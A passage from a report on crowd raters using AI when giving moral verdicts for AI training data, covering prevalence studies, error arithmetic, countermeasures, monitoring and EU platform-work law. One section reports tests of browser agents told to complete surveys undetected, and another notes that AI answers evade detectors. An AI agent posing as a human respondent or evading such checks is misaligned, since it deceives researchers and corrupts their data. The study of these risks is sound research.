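| 5-minute survey, request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| 5-minute survey | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| 5-minute survey, copy and paste disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 27.5%, estimated differently |

The first four figures count people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. Some other signals were consistent with these. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 people. Suspected users also tended to call a red ball "spherical" where others called it "round". Switching browser tabs was a poor indicator, with many false alarms and misses. Completion time didn't help either. Suspected users took a median of ten minutes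 and the others six, but this difference could be due to chance.

These are all rates of suspected AI use, because nobody knows which answers an AI wrote. Xu and Malkin had tried to solve this in a pilot by assigning 88 students to use an LLM or not, but the students behaved too differently from online workers for the results to apply to those workers. The groups are also small, and the 8 percent on Prolific is four people.

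Even so, the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, though participants on both took the same survey and had approval rates above 98 percent on earlier work. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8 percent of participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of those participants may have been working together, which would make their answers dependent even if they didn't use AI.

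The lowest estimate, which is also based on the most data, comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the times when they did studies on Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1 percent of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026, with no detectable rise over time. About 68 percent of the workers had used it for at least one submission. The 1 percent figure excludes other chatbots, which three quarters of the workers also used. It also covers all kinds of studies, so use could still be heavy on a few tedious ones.

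### What a partial reduction is worth

Most restrictions leave some AI use in place, and the example of the 25 raters can show how much that matters. Suppose that a share q of the verdicts come from raters who give the AI's answer half the weight, while the rest come from unaided raters. The AI's error then enters the average with a weight of q/2, and the variance of the average of n verdicts is

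(1 − 0.75q)/n + 0.0625q²

The first term comes from the raters' own errors and the second from the AI's. Because q is squared, halving AI use cuts the shared error to a quarter.

| Share of verdicts with AI | Variance, 25 verdicts on one item | Variance, 10,000 similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0397 | 0.00011 |
| 15% | 0.0369 | 0.0015 |
| 30% | 0.0366 | 0.0057 |
| 84% | 0.0589 | 0.0441 |
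| 100% | 0.0725 | 0.0625 |

The last column assumes, as before, that the AI makes the same error in every case of the kind. AI use raises the total error once its share exceeds 12/n. In a pool of 25, AI use therefore reduces the error unless its share reaches 48 percent. In a pool of 10,000 similar cases, the threshold is 0.12 percent. If the share in this larger pool is 30 percent, the AI's error makes up nearly the whole total, and a restriction that halves use removes about three quarters of it. If the share is 1 percent, AI use adds only about 6 percent to an already tiny error, so a costly restriction would bring the developer almost no benefit.

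### Requests and pledges

Asking raters not to use AI takes almost no effort and stops those who would respect the rule if they knew it, and there seem to be many of them. Stanford's business school describes a survey in which about two thirds of respondents said they had never used an LLM to answer open survey questions, and many of those thought doing so would be cheating. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* advises researchers to explain the reason for the rule and repeat it before important questions.

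*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies on Prolific, the second of which is the largest experiment on asking people not to use AI. The first study found that about a third of 168 people used an LLM to summarize an abstract when the instructions didn't mention AI. The second gave the same task to 720 people, divided into nine groups. The instructions contained no request, an indirect request to write "in your own words", or a direct request not to use AI, with a warning about monitoring. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The table gives a classifier's estimates of LLM use, each uncertain by roughly five or six percentage points.

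| | No obstacle | Text as image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request not to use AI with an obstacle to using it cut use by nearly half. The request alone lowered the classifier's estimate of AI use by less than four points, while the share of people who admitted to using AI fell from 15.8 to 3 percent. The groups are small, but the most likely explanation is that the request made some people stop using AI and others stop admitting it.

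Summaries written after the direct request also contained 6.2 percent fewer of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information, counting only summaries that the classifier judged to be human. Veselovsky and colleagues take this as a loss of quality. The difference may partly reflect AI-assisted summaries that the classifier missed, which would have raised the keyword scores of the groups that received no request. Summaries it labeled as AI-written kept more keywords than those it labeled as human, but they resembled each other much more. In writing, too, AI help seems to improve individual answers while making them less varied.

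Xu and Malkin asked one group to agree to complete the survey without AI, explaining that they needed real people's real opinions. They suspected four of the 50 people in the comparison group of using AI, and nobody in the group that was asked. The result is inconclusive because four cases are too few for even the largest possible reduction to be statistically significant.

Asking raters not to use AI may work better if they expect a person to look at their answers. *When an AI Judges Your Work* reports that human assessment reduced participants' use of LLMs, and links this to earlier findings that the presence of people deters dishonesty. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written answers online, warns that such a request can also backfire by giving people the idea of using AI.

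The main weakness of asking raters not to use AI is that those who ignore the request usually face no penalty. Sehgal and colleagues found submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT despite a visible ban. The study's organizers had made a payment decision on 60 of these, and they paid for all 60.

### Contract bans and dismissal

AI companies and their suppliers go further and dismiss people for using AI. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes contractors who work on OpenAI's models, based on internal documents and interviews with three of them. Some of their work is close to moral rating. On one project, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge, among other things, whether the replies flatter the user. According to one document, the company's projects can include more than ten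 thousand contractors.

The rules forbid both contractors and the reviewers who check their work to use AI. Reviewers may not even use grammar checkers or AI translation. They are instructed not to use AI detectors, described in the instructions as unreliable, and not to reveal why they suspect someone. They should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The clues include repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, and very fast work. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught". Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

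These accounts show that the bans exist and that companies act on them, but not how many contractors use AI undetected. How well the bans deter raters depends on that number, because a rater who saves an hour a day with a chatbot has little reason to stop if nobody ever notices.

OpenAI's distrust of detectors has some support. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors easily catch naive AI use but do little better than chance when an AI agent answers the whole survey as an invented respondent. Signs in the respondent's behavior worked better, though targeted instructions to the AI could remove individual signs.

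AI use is also hard to punish fairly when it is rare. Suppose AI helps with 1 percent of submissions, and reviewers correctly flag 90 percent of those but wrongly flag 2 percent of the rest. In 10,000 submissions, they would flag 90 correctly and 198 wrongly, so more than two thirds of the flags would be wrong. If AI helped with 84 percent of submissions, hardly any of the flags would be wrong. Prolific tells researchers that the measures it recommends against AI use don't by themselves justify rejecting anyone's work.

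Judging people on many submissions instead of one reduces this problem, and it suits the way people use AI. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64 percent of the AI-assisted submissions, and 0.4 percent of the other workers' submissions were assisted. If a developer could identify such people, dismissing them would more than halve AI use and, by the arithmetic above, remove about five sixths of the shared error.

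The threat of dismissal can't make raters care about the work. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Random choices add error that averages out, but deliberately bad ones bias the results toward worse answers. Both could appear in a dataset even if no rater took advice from AI.

### Blocking copy and paste

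Disabling copy and paste makes it harder to move a question into a chatbot and the answer back, but people can still type both. In the 720-person experiment, the block alone lowered estimated LLM use only from 27.6 to 24.1 percent.

Xu and Malkin blocked pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, where AI use was highest, and got poor data. Of these people, 29.4 percent gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open question, or "traffic jam" when asked what companies should do with personal data. Keystroke data was missing from 13.7 percent of responses, but from none in the other conditions. The people who sent those responses may have altered or switched off the code that recorded their typing and blocked pasting. Some answers still read like a chatbot's, including one of 72 words on having dinner with the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace.

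Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5 percent of this group used an LLM. Comparing that with the 83.7 percent in the group without a block would exaggerate the effect, because most users in that group were identified by their pasting, which the block prevented. The only measure available for both groups is the share of people who admitted to using AI, which was 31.4 percent with the block and 38.8 percent without it. That difference could easily be chance. Admissions are also unreliable, since people who click at random will sometimes admit to things they haven't done. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave copy and paste enabled and record when people use it. They suspect that a block would work better on other platforms, but think milder measures may be enough for the well-intentioned people there.

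Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) report in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that 45 percent of participants in their pilot on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove AI use, but it made the researchers suspicious. For the main study, they blocked copying and pasting and added several tests for automated programs. Only 4.7 percent of participants then tried to copy or paste, but a few who had passed every test still gave identical nonsensical answers.

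### Showing questions as images

A question shown as a picture can't be copied as text. In 2023, showing questions this way lowered estimated LLM use from 27.6 to 21.5 percent, and to 15.9 percent when combined with a direct request not to use LLMs. Blocking copy and paste was about as effective. The measure is much less effective now because the leading chatbots can read images. Veselovsky and colleagues noted in 2023 that tools were gaining this ability, and Rilla and colleagues list it as the measure's main weakness.

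Showing text as an image mostly burdens honest raters. Long passages are tiring to read this way, and blind raters who use screen-reading software may not be able to read them at all. A developer comparing two long chatbot replies would have to turn both into images, and raters who find the images hard to read have one more reason to ask a chatbot which reply is better.

### Browser agents

Browser agents are AI systems that can open a web page, read it and fill it in by themselves. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of them among their participants in 2025, so in February 2026 they tested three commercial agents (Claude, Gemini and Perplexity) on three versions of the survey. They told the agents either just to fill in the survey, to do so as someone with a strong opinion about new technology, or to do so without being detected. They ran each combination ten times, for 270 runs in all. The table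 shows how many of the 30 runs for each agent and survey version completed the survey.

| Survey | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| Request not to use AI | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Copy and paste disabled | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A polite request stopped Claude completely, but a technical block had no effect on it. The block worked better than the request for Perplexity, which pasted its answers. In the seven runs that Perplexity completed despite the request, it chose the option saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid AI, so a researcher could have filtered out those responses. When the surveys asked about AI use, the agents nearly always disclosed it. Agents instructed to avoid detection completed fewer surveys, apparently because the instruction drew their attention to the need for genuine answers.

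A request is therefore worth including for browser agents, even if it has little effect on people. But each combination was run only ten times, the products change every few months, and the results depend on how the agents' makers train them. More detailed instructions might also have made the agents less honest.

As of early 2026, few people seemed to use agents in this way. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found text probably not written by a human in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but in around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool, so it had an interest in the result. But the gap between companies resembles the one between Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and it suggests that the choice of supplier can matter more than any obstacle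 on the survey page.

### Locked-down browsers

A locked-down browser blocks other programs and websites for the length of a task. Some schools and universities require one for exams that students take on their own computers. Xu and Malkin propose that online research platforms offer something similar. It would stop a rater from opening a chatbot in another tab and should stop most browser agents.

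A milder restriction is just to remind people to stay on the page. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the group without AI saw a warning whenever they left the task. The researchers also saved a copy of each person's text every minute. They still found direct evidence of AI use, such as fragments of chatbot conversations, for 6 percent of the group, and suspicious jumps in text length for another 7 percent.

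A full lock should do better, but it controls only one device, and most raters have a phone within reach. Catching phone use would require watching the rater through a camera, which raises the same privacy problems as screen monitoring. Raters must also install software that takes control of their computer. Some will refuse, and others work on shared or employer-owned machines that don't allow it. If these people's moral views differ from those of other raters, excluding them changes whose views the ratings represent.

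Examination bodies have more experience with remote supervision, and some have given up on it. ACCA, a global body for accountants, decided to hold its scheduled examinations in test centers from March 2026, except in countries that have none. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports that ACCA's chief executive said online safeguards could no longer keep up with the sophistication of cheating, particularly with AI. The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, made a similar change in August 2026 for its multiple-choice section, which resembles most rating tasks in that candidates only select an answer. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links that change to a scandal, so AI may not have been the main reason. Candidates also have much more to gain from cheating than raters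 do, so a safeguard that fails in an examination might be good enough for rating.

### Supervised rooms

The strictest arrangement is to have raters work in a supervised room on prepared computers. This can stop every kind of in-task AI use described so far, including a phone under the desk, but like any ban during work, it doesn't remove the influence of chatbots used at home. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students in the group without AI heard a script that named the forbidden tools. They worked on computers where the permitted websites were already open, and supervisors recorded any violations. As a check on the supervisors, the researchers later asked students which AI tools they had used. One of the permitted sites was Google, whose results often include an AI-written summary, so even a supervised room needs a carefully chosen list of sites.

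Rooms are expensive and have to be near the people who use them. For the August 2026 LSAT, the organizers planned seats for more than 32,000 people. After ACCA's announcement, PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reported complaints that Northern Ireland had only one center, that Devon and Cornwall had none, and that one student faced a round trip of 280 miles. Hardly anyone will travel for an hour of paid rating the way accountants will for a qualification. If raters could work only in such rooms, most of them would be people who live nearby, and the pool could easily lose more variety in moral views than the ban on AI preserves.

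One compromise is to have a small reference panel rate a sample of the items under supervision. If the panel's verdicts differ systematically from those of the main pool, AI use is one possible reason, but panel members may also differ from the other raters or answer differently because someone is watching. Velutharambath and colleagues quote a researcher who prefers a small in-house group and regularly spot-checks its answers. Such a group is easier to supervise, but colleagues who discuss cases with each other can develop a common view and make the same errors even without AI.

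### From written answers to clicks

The summarizing experiments and the drone survey both looked for AI in people's writing. Xu and Malkin measured LLM use only on open questions, not on multiple-choice ones. Their results suggest that many suspected users answered the multiple-choice questions without AI. Only 67.4 percent of suspected users passed an easy comprehension question, compared with 90.9 percent of the others, although three leading chatbots all got it right. Suspected users also gave different opinions on six of nine multiple-choice questions. For example, they were more comfortable with a drone filming their bedroom. Xu and Malkin can't tell whether those opinions came from an AI or from careless clicking, and neither could a developer whose dataset consists only of clicks.

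Raters may be less tempted to use AI when they only have to click on an answer. Writing a 100-word summary takes several minutes, and a chatbot can write most of it. Choosing between two short answers takes a few seconds, which is less time than it takes to ask a chatbot. The temptation is stronger when the answers run to several pages or the moral question is hard, because the rater then has more to read or think about. AI saves the most time on these items, which are also the ones where a developer most needs an independent judgment.

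People do use AI for answers of this kind. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 52.6 percent of the assisted submissions contained AI help with a choice, a rating or another answer from a fixed range, and 55.1 percent contained help with an attitude, an evaluation or another personal answer. Submissions with the first kind of help made up about half a percent of all 712,930 submissions. The rate for rating tasks is unknown because nobody counted how many of the submissions were rating tasks.

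Restrictions also work differently when raters click an answer instead of writing one. Blocking paste doesn't affect the answer, since a rater can read a chatbot's opinion on another screen and then click. The block, like the use of images, can only make it harder to get the question into the chatbot. Enforcement is weakened even more, because a click has none of the word choice or punctuation that OpenAI's reviewers look for, and Prolific's automated check for LLM use covers only free-text questions. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labeled posts about well-being, dealt with this by banning AI, blocking known browser agents and flagging anyone who selected and copied a post. The paper acknowledges that no protocol can fully rule out AI use.

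A developer could ask raters to explain each verdict in a sentence, which reviewers could then check for copying. But this would turn a task that takes seconds into a writing task, and people in the experiments used AI most on writing tasks. Without explanations, the developer has to look for copying in the pattern of the labels, which requires statistics across many raters and items.

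## Logging AI use and asking raters to disclose it

A developer can limit the harm from raters' AI use without forbidding it by recording which verdicts had AI help, then excluding those verdicts, giving them less weight, or comparing them with the rest. The information can come from the raters, events on the web page, automated checks by the platform supplying the raters, screenshots, or an AI assistant built into the rating tool. These sources differ in what they miss and how much they reveal about a rater's private life.

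### What a log is worth

The example of the 25 raters shows when a log helps. Suppose that 10 of them give an AI's answer half the weight, the other 15 work alone, and the log identifies every assisted verdict. The average of the 15 unaided verdicts has a variance of 1/15, and the average of the 10 assisted ones has a variance of 0.25/10 + 0.0625, where the second term comes from the AI error they share. The most precise combination weights each average in inverse proportion to its variance. The table compares this combination with two simpler treatments. The last column repeats the calculation for 10,000 similar cases, 40 percent of them with AI help, in which the AI always makes the same error.

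| Treatment | Variance, 25 verdicts on one item | Variance, 10,000 similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Count every verdict equally | 0.0380 | 0.0101 |
| Leave out assisted verdicts | 0.0667 | 0.00017 |
| Weight the two groups by precision | 0.0378 | 0.00017 |

With 25 verdicts, leaving out the assisted ones raises the error by three quarters, because each is more accurate than an unaided one and there are too few for their shared error to matter much. Even the best weighting hardly improves on ignoring the log. With 10,000 cases, leaving out the assisted verdicts cuts the error to a sixtieth. Weighting them instead gains almost nothing more, since all 4,000 together are worth only about 16 unaided ones. A log is useful mainly for large training datasets, where the developer can exclude the verdicts logged as assisted.

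The log can be quite inaccurate and still help. If it identifies 80 percent of the assisted verdicts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, excluding everything it flags lowers the error in the large dataset from 0.0101 to 0.0011. If it identifies only half and flags nothing wrongly, the error is 0.0040. In the first case, the false flags remove 300 of 6,000 unassisted verdicts. This hardly matters if the 300 are a random selection, but it matters more if a check tends to flag people who write in a second language, because their views would then count for less. If AI use were banned and punished by dismissal, any of those 300 flags could lead to someone losing their job.

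Excluding AI-assisted verdicts also removes data where the developer most needs it. Raters probably use AI most often on long or difficult items, so the few remaining verdicts on those items come from people who found them easy. Sending the items to new raters would help. Velutharambath and colleagues also advise researchers to run their analysis with and without the suspect answers. Similar results are reassuring only if the log records most AI use, since otherwise both analyses contain nearly the same errors.

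### How researchers handle suspected AI use

Most people who collect written answers online have no such log and rely on suspicion. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen LLM use in their data. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years of experience. Newer researchers may overlook AI use, but experienced ones have also had more chances to see it.

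Of the 44, 41 had expected LLM use, and 31 of those had taken precautions. Twenty-one had warned workers against it, 19 had included attention checks (questions that anyone who reads carefully will get right), ten had disabled copy and paste, and six had added puzzles meant to stop automated programs. Five of the ten who expected LLM use but took no precautions were unsure what to do.

They relied mostly on impressions. Twenty-eight mentioned a writing style that looked like AI, and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Only five used detection software. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI.

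The researchers could report more than one response to suspect answers. Twenty-five excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis, and six kept them without any special treatment. Seventeen rejected the work, 17 blocked the worker, seven withheld payment, and 13 took no action against anyone. Labeling and separate analysis are both ways of logging AI use, and each was less than half as common as exclusion. They let researchers find out later how AI changed the answers.

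### Asking raters

The easiest way to log AI use is to ask raters about it after each verdict. Where some AI use is acceptable, Velutharambath and colleagues advise giving workers concrete examples of what is and isn't allowed, then recording which tool they used, what kind of help it gave, and how much they relied on it. For moral verdicts, the kind of help matters most. A rater who asks a chatbot what "power of attorney" means can still give an independent verdict, but one who asks it which of two replies is better probably can't. Recording the tool is useful because raters who consulted the same system are more likely to share an error.

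Self-reports miss raters who lie and raters who don't realize they used AI, for instance because they read the AI-generated summary at the top of a search page. They also include some false admissions from raters who click at random.

Whether raters admit to using AI depends heavily on the rules. In the 720-person experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, forbidding LLM use reduced admissions far more than it reduced the classifier's estimate of actual use. If the admissions were true, more than half of the users disclosed their use when the instructions didn't mention AI, but only about one in seven did when the instructions forbade it. A ban can therefore make the self-report log nearly useless without stopping most of the AI use.

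Raters who can be fired for using AI have a reason to hide it, since admitting it may guarantee dismissal, while they might never be caught. Few can afford to lose the job. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and 86 percent of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short to do the work accurately. A high rate of disclosed AI use may therefore be a sign that the developer allows too little time.

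A disclosure scheme is more likely to work if raters receive full pay when they disclose AI use and risk a penalty only for concealing it. This makes unaided verdicts more expensive. If raters use AI for 40 percent of verdicts, a developer that wants 10,000 unaided ones must pay for about 16,700 in total. Raters must also believe that disclosure won't count against them. If people who disclose AI use get fewer tasks afterwards, others will stop disclosing it, so the developer should keep the reports away from whoever assigns work.

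Nine of the 155 researchers who answered the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it. Nobody had told them not to, and they faced no penalty for admitting it. The team left these nine researchers' written comments out of one analysis, and a developer could likewise exclude verdicts that raters say they used AI to reach. We can't know how many other respondents used AI without saying so.

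If raters don't trust any promise, a developer can still estimate how common AI use is with randomized response, a technique for asking embarrassing questions. Each rater secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" after heads and answers truthfully after tails. If 60 percent of raters say yes, about 50 points come from heads and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, which means about 20 percent have used AI. With 1,000 raters, the estimate is uncertain by about six percentage points. A "yes" may only reflect the coin toss, so the developer can't tell which verdicts to exclude, but it can judge whether a more detailed log is worth building.

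### Page events and automated checks

A rating page can record when someone copies the item, pastes text, leaves the tab or gives a verdict, along with their typing and mouse movements. Copying and pasting were the most useful signals in Xu and Malkin's drone survey, but raters who only click have nothing to paste, and they might copy an item to translate it or keep notes. The page also can't record a question typed into a phone. If raters learn that copying leads to penalties, they can switch to a phone or photograph the screen, and the log will then show less copying even though AI use hasn't fallen.

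Velutharambath and colleagues suggest light monitoring of this kind for studies that permit some AI use, to understand how much raters rely on it and not to exclude them. Copying an item is weak evidence against an individual rater, so the signal is better suited to studying raters in aggregate. A developer can compare thousands of verdicts given after copying with thousands given without it.

Some platforms also run automated checks for LLM use. Prolific's authenticity checks could cover a rater's written explanation but not a choice between two replies. The very low flag rates in a study that Prolific funded could mean that almost everyone wrote their own answers or that the tool missed many that an AI wrote. To find out which, researchers need to test the tool on answers whose origin they know, including some produced the way real workers use AI. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude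 from earlier research that nobody can yet reliably separate human from AI-assisted free-text answers. Detectors are much less accurate when someone paraphrases the AI's text, and answers that mix human and AI writing are even harder to classify.

Agents that complete surveys on their own are much harder to detect than people who get help from AI, according to a 2025 paper by Westwood that Velutharambath and colleagues cite. The paper also found that LLM answers can pass standard quality checks. Attention checks, the second most common precaution in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, catch people who don't read the questions, so they miss agents, which read every question. The behavioral signs that Wang and colleagues tested are more useful for detecting agents.

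Asking raters about AI use is also worthwhile, because the commercial agents that Xu and Malkin tested nearly always disclosed it, though someone who builds an agent to earn money from rating would presumably instruct it to lie. When an agent runs an account, all the verdicts come from the AI, so the developer should exclude the whole account, not just single verdicts.

### Screen capture

Screen capture can show what raters read in other windows. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes its use at Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI where freelancers write prompts and rank chatbot answers. Under a notice dated August 19, 2026, a program takes a screenshot about once a minute on some projects, and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include other tabs, notifications and information about third parties. Scale says it deletes ordinary screenshots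 after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and may keep video for 90 days. It also says the program can't record through the webcam or microphone.

Screenshots taken once a minute miss many short consultations. If a rater spends 20 seconds reading a chatbot's opinion, the chance that a screenshot catches it is one in three. Over ten such consultations, the chance of catching at least one is 98 percent. Screen capture is therefore better at identifying frequent AI users than at identifying which verdicts were assisted. That is still useful if a few people account for most AI use, as in the study by Sehgal and colleagues.

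False positives are likely because the items being rated are often chatbot replies. A program that detects chatbot text would have to distinguish those replies from a chatbot's advice about them. A rater might also have a chatbot open for something unrelated, such as planning dinner. A mistake could cost one of Outlier's freelancers money because, according to the notice, automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single picture. These penalties also give raters who want advice a strong reason to get it on a phone, which the program can't monitor.

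### An assistant inside the rating tool

A developer can instead put an assistant into the rating tool and ask raters to use no other. The tool then logs every question and reply, with the time and the item, so the developer can see whether a rater asked for a definition or an opinion, and whether before or after choosing an answer. The log misses only what raters ask elsewhere. Some will go elsewhere if they don't want an employer to read their questions about, say, a case that resembles their own divorce, and more will if the developer penalizes heavy use.

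The developer knows what the AI answered, so it can try to undo the AI's influence. If a rater gave the AI half the weight, their own view was twice their verdict, minus the AI's answer. Making this correction for the ten assisted raters in the example would restore 25 independent verdicts. Adding the AI's own answer once would then bring the variance back to 0.0345, lower than for any treatment in the table.

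The correction works only if the developer knows how much weight the raters gave the AI. If the true weight was 30 percent, the formula subtracts too much, and the shared error variance rises from 0.0225 to 0.04. The correction increases this variance whenever the true weight is below one third. The developer can measure reliance by collecting one verdict before the rater sees the AI's answer and another after. The correction can't be applied to yes-or-no verdicts, because there is no number to subtract from.

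The tool can also run an experiment by offering the assistant on a random half of occasions. The difference between the verdicts in the two halves then measures the effect of offering it. Comparing assisted with unaided verdicts in an ordinary log is misleading, because raters choose when to ask and do so on harder items. With 400 verdicts in each half, a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations would just reach statistical significance. A shift as small as the one Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of covert argument would need about 6,600 verdicts in each half to do so. If raters consult their own chatbot when the assistant is unavailable, the measured effect will be too small.

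The greatest danger of approving an assistant is that more raters will use it. Raters who used to work alone now have a chatbot beside every item, and those who used different systems now use the same one. If the share of assisted verdicts rose from 15 to 84 percent, the shared error in a large set of similar cases would be about 31 times larger, and excluding the assisted verdicts would leave the developer with 16 percent of its data. An assistant that explains words and facts but gives no opinions would reduce this risk, though its choice of facts could still push every rater in the same direction.

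### What monitoring costs raters

Monitoring already makes some raters feel watched, and a group of them has taken legal action. On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Noyb's announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, puts the number of Outlier's freelancers at more than 900,000.

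*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that noyb alleges Outlier tracks freelancers with advertising and analytics tools, subjects them to repeated biometric identity checks, and leaves their requests for their own data unanswered. Some of the alleged tracking is more detailed than logging page events requires. According to a Reuters report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), the complaints describe up to 19 trackers and recordings of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session.

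Scale calls the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and says it discloses its practices and contributors consent to them. No regulator had ruled when Rijo wrote. For screen monitoring, however, the notice relies on the company's "legitimate interests" under the GDPR, a legal ground that requires weighing the business's needs against people's rights. As Popular AI points out, the notice explicitly does not rely on consent. Freelancers may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

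Identity checks are still useful because accounts can be sold. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. When someone works under a bought account, the log tracks a different person from the one who registered. One buyer with five accounts would also submit five verdicts with the same errors, even without using AI.

Stored monitoring data can also leak. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, the supplier of contractors whose contracts forbid LLM use, confirmed a security breach in early April 2026. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter of June 25 to the people affected, an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded personal information. The copy on the Massachusetts government's website has a blank where each letter names the kind of data taken. In a separate notice,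 quoted in teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Mercor said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use.

The lawsuits against Mercor, which numbered at least seven class actions by April 22, describe something much worse (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). According to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents some of the plaintiffs, one suit alleges that the intruder took about four terabytes of data from a platform that held recorded interviews, facial biometrics, tax and banking details, and screenshots of personal devices captured with a monitoring program called Insightful. Plaintiffs also claim that Mercor monitored contractors' computer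 activity and shared the data with clients, according to teiss' *Mercor faces class-action lawsuits after data breach exposes contractor information*. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative. The breach and the download are confirmed, but the exposure of screenshots and biometric data remains an allegation.

A developer can avoid much of this risk by storing less. To exclude assisted verdicts, it needs to know only whether each verdict was assisted, and perhaps what kind of help the rater had. A program on the rater's computer could determine this from the pictures, then delete them without sending them anywhere. Raters would then have less evidence to contest a false flag, but this matters little if a flag never affects their pay.

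### Legal limits in the European Union

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) limits the data that companies organizing work through apps and websites may collect about workers, including the self-employed. Article 7 bars the companies' automated systems from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, and from collecting personal data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. The systems also may not use data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union, or to infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, health, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs. They may not identify someone by comparing their biometric data with a database of many people, but they may check a face against a picture that the same person supplied earlier if other law allows it.

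None of this prevents a developer from recording raters' questions to an approved assistant during paid work. Screen capture is riskier because it can include private messages. The ban on inferring beliefs matters especially for moral rating, because a rater's verdicts and questions to an assistant can reveal a lot about their politics or religion. A system that used those verdicts and questions to sort raters by outlook would probably break the ban.

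The directive also covers how companies use a log. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, and platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Workers can also contest significant decisions and ask for a human to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). If Outlier's automated detections suspend accounts without a human decision, that would conflict with these rules.

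EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. So of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints, only Italy has adopted the new rules.

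Elsewhere, raters generally can't invoke the directive against a private company until their own country passes a law to implement it. The GDPR still applies, and regulators have already acted against automated dismissals without the directive. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros for using automated systems to fire drivers, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

A developer with raters in many countries may have detailed logs of AI use in some and little more than self-reports in others. Raters in the countries without detailed logs would then seem to use AI less, and more of their AI-assisted verdicts would remain in the dataset.

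## Scoring labels for information an AI could not supply

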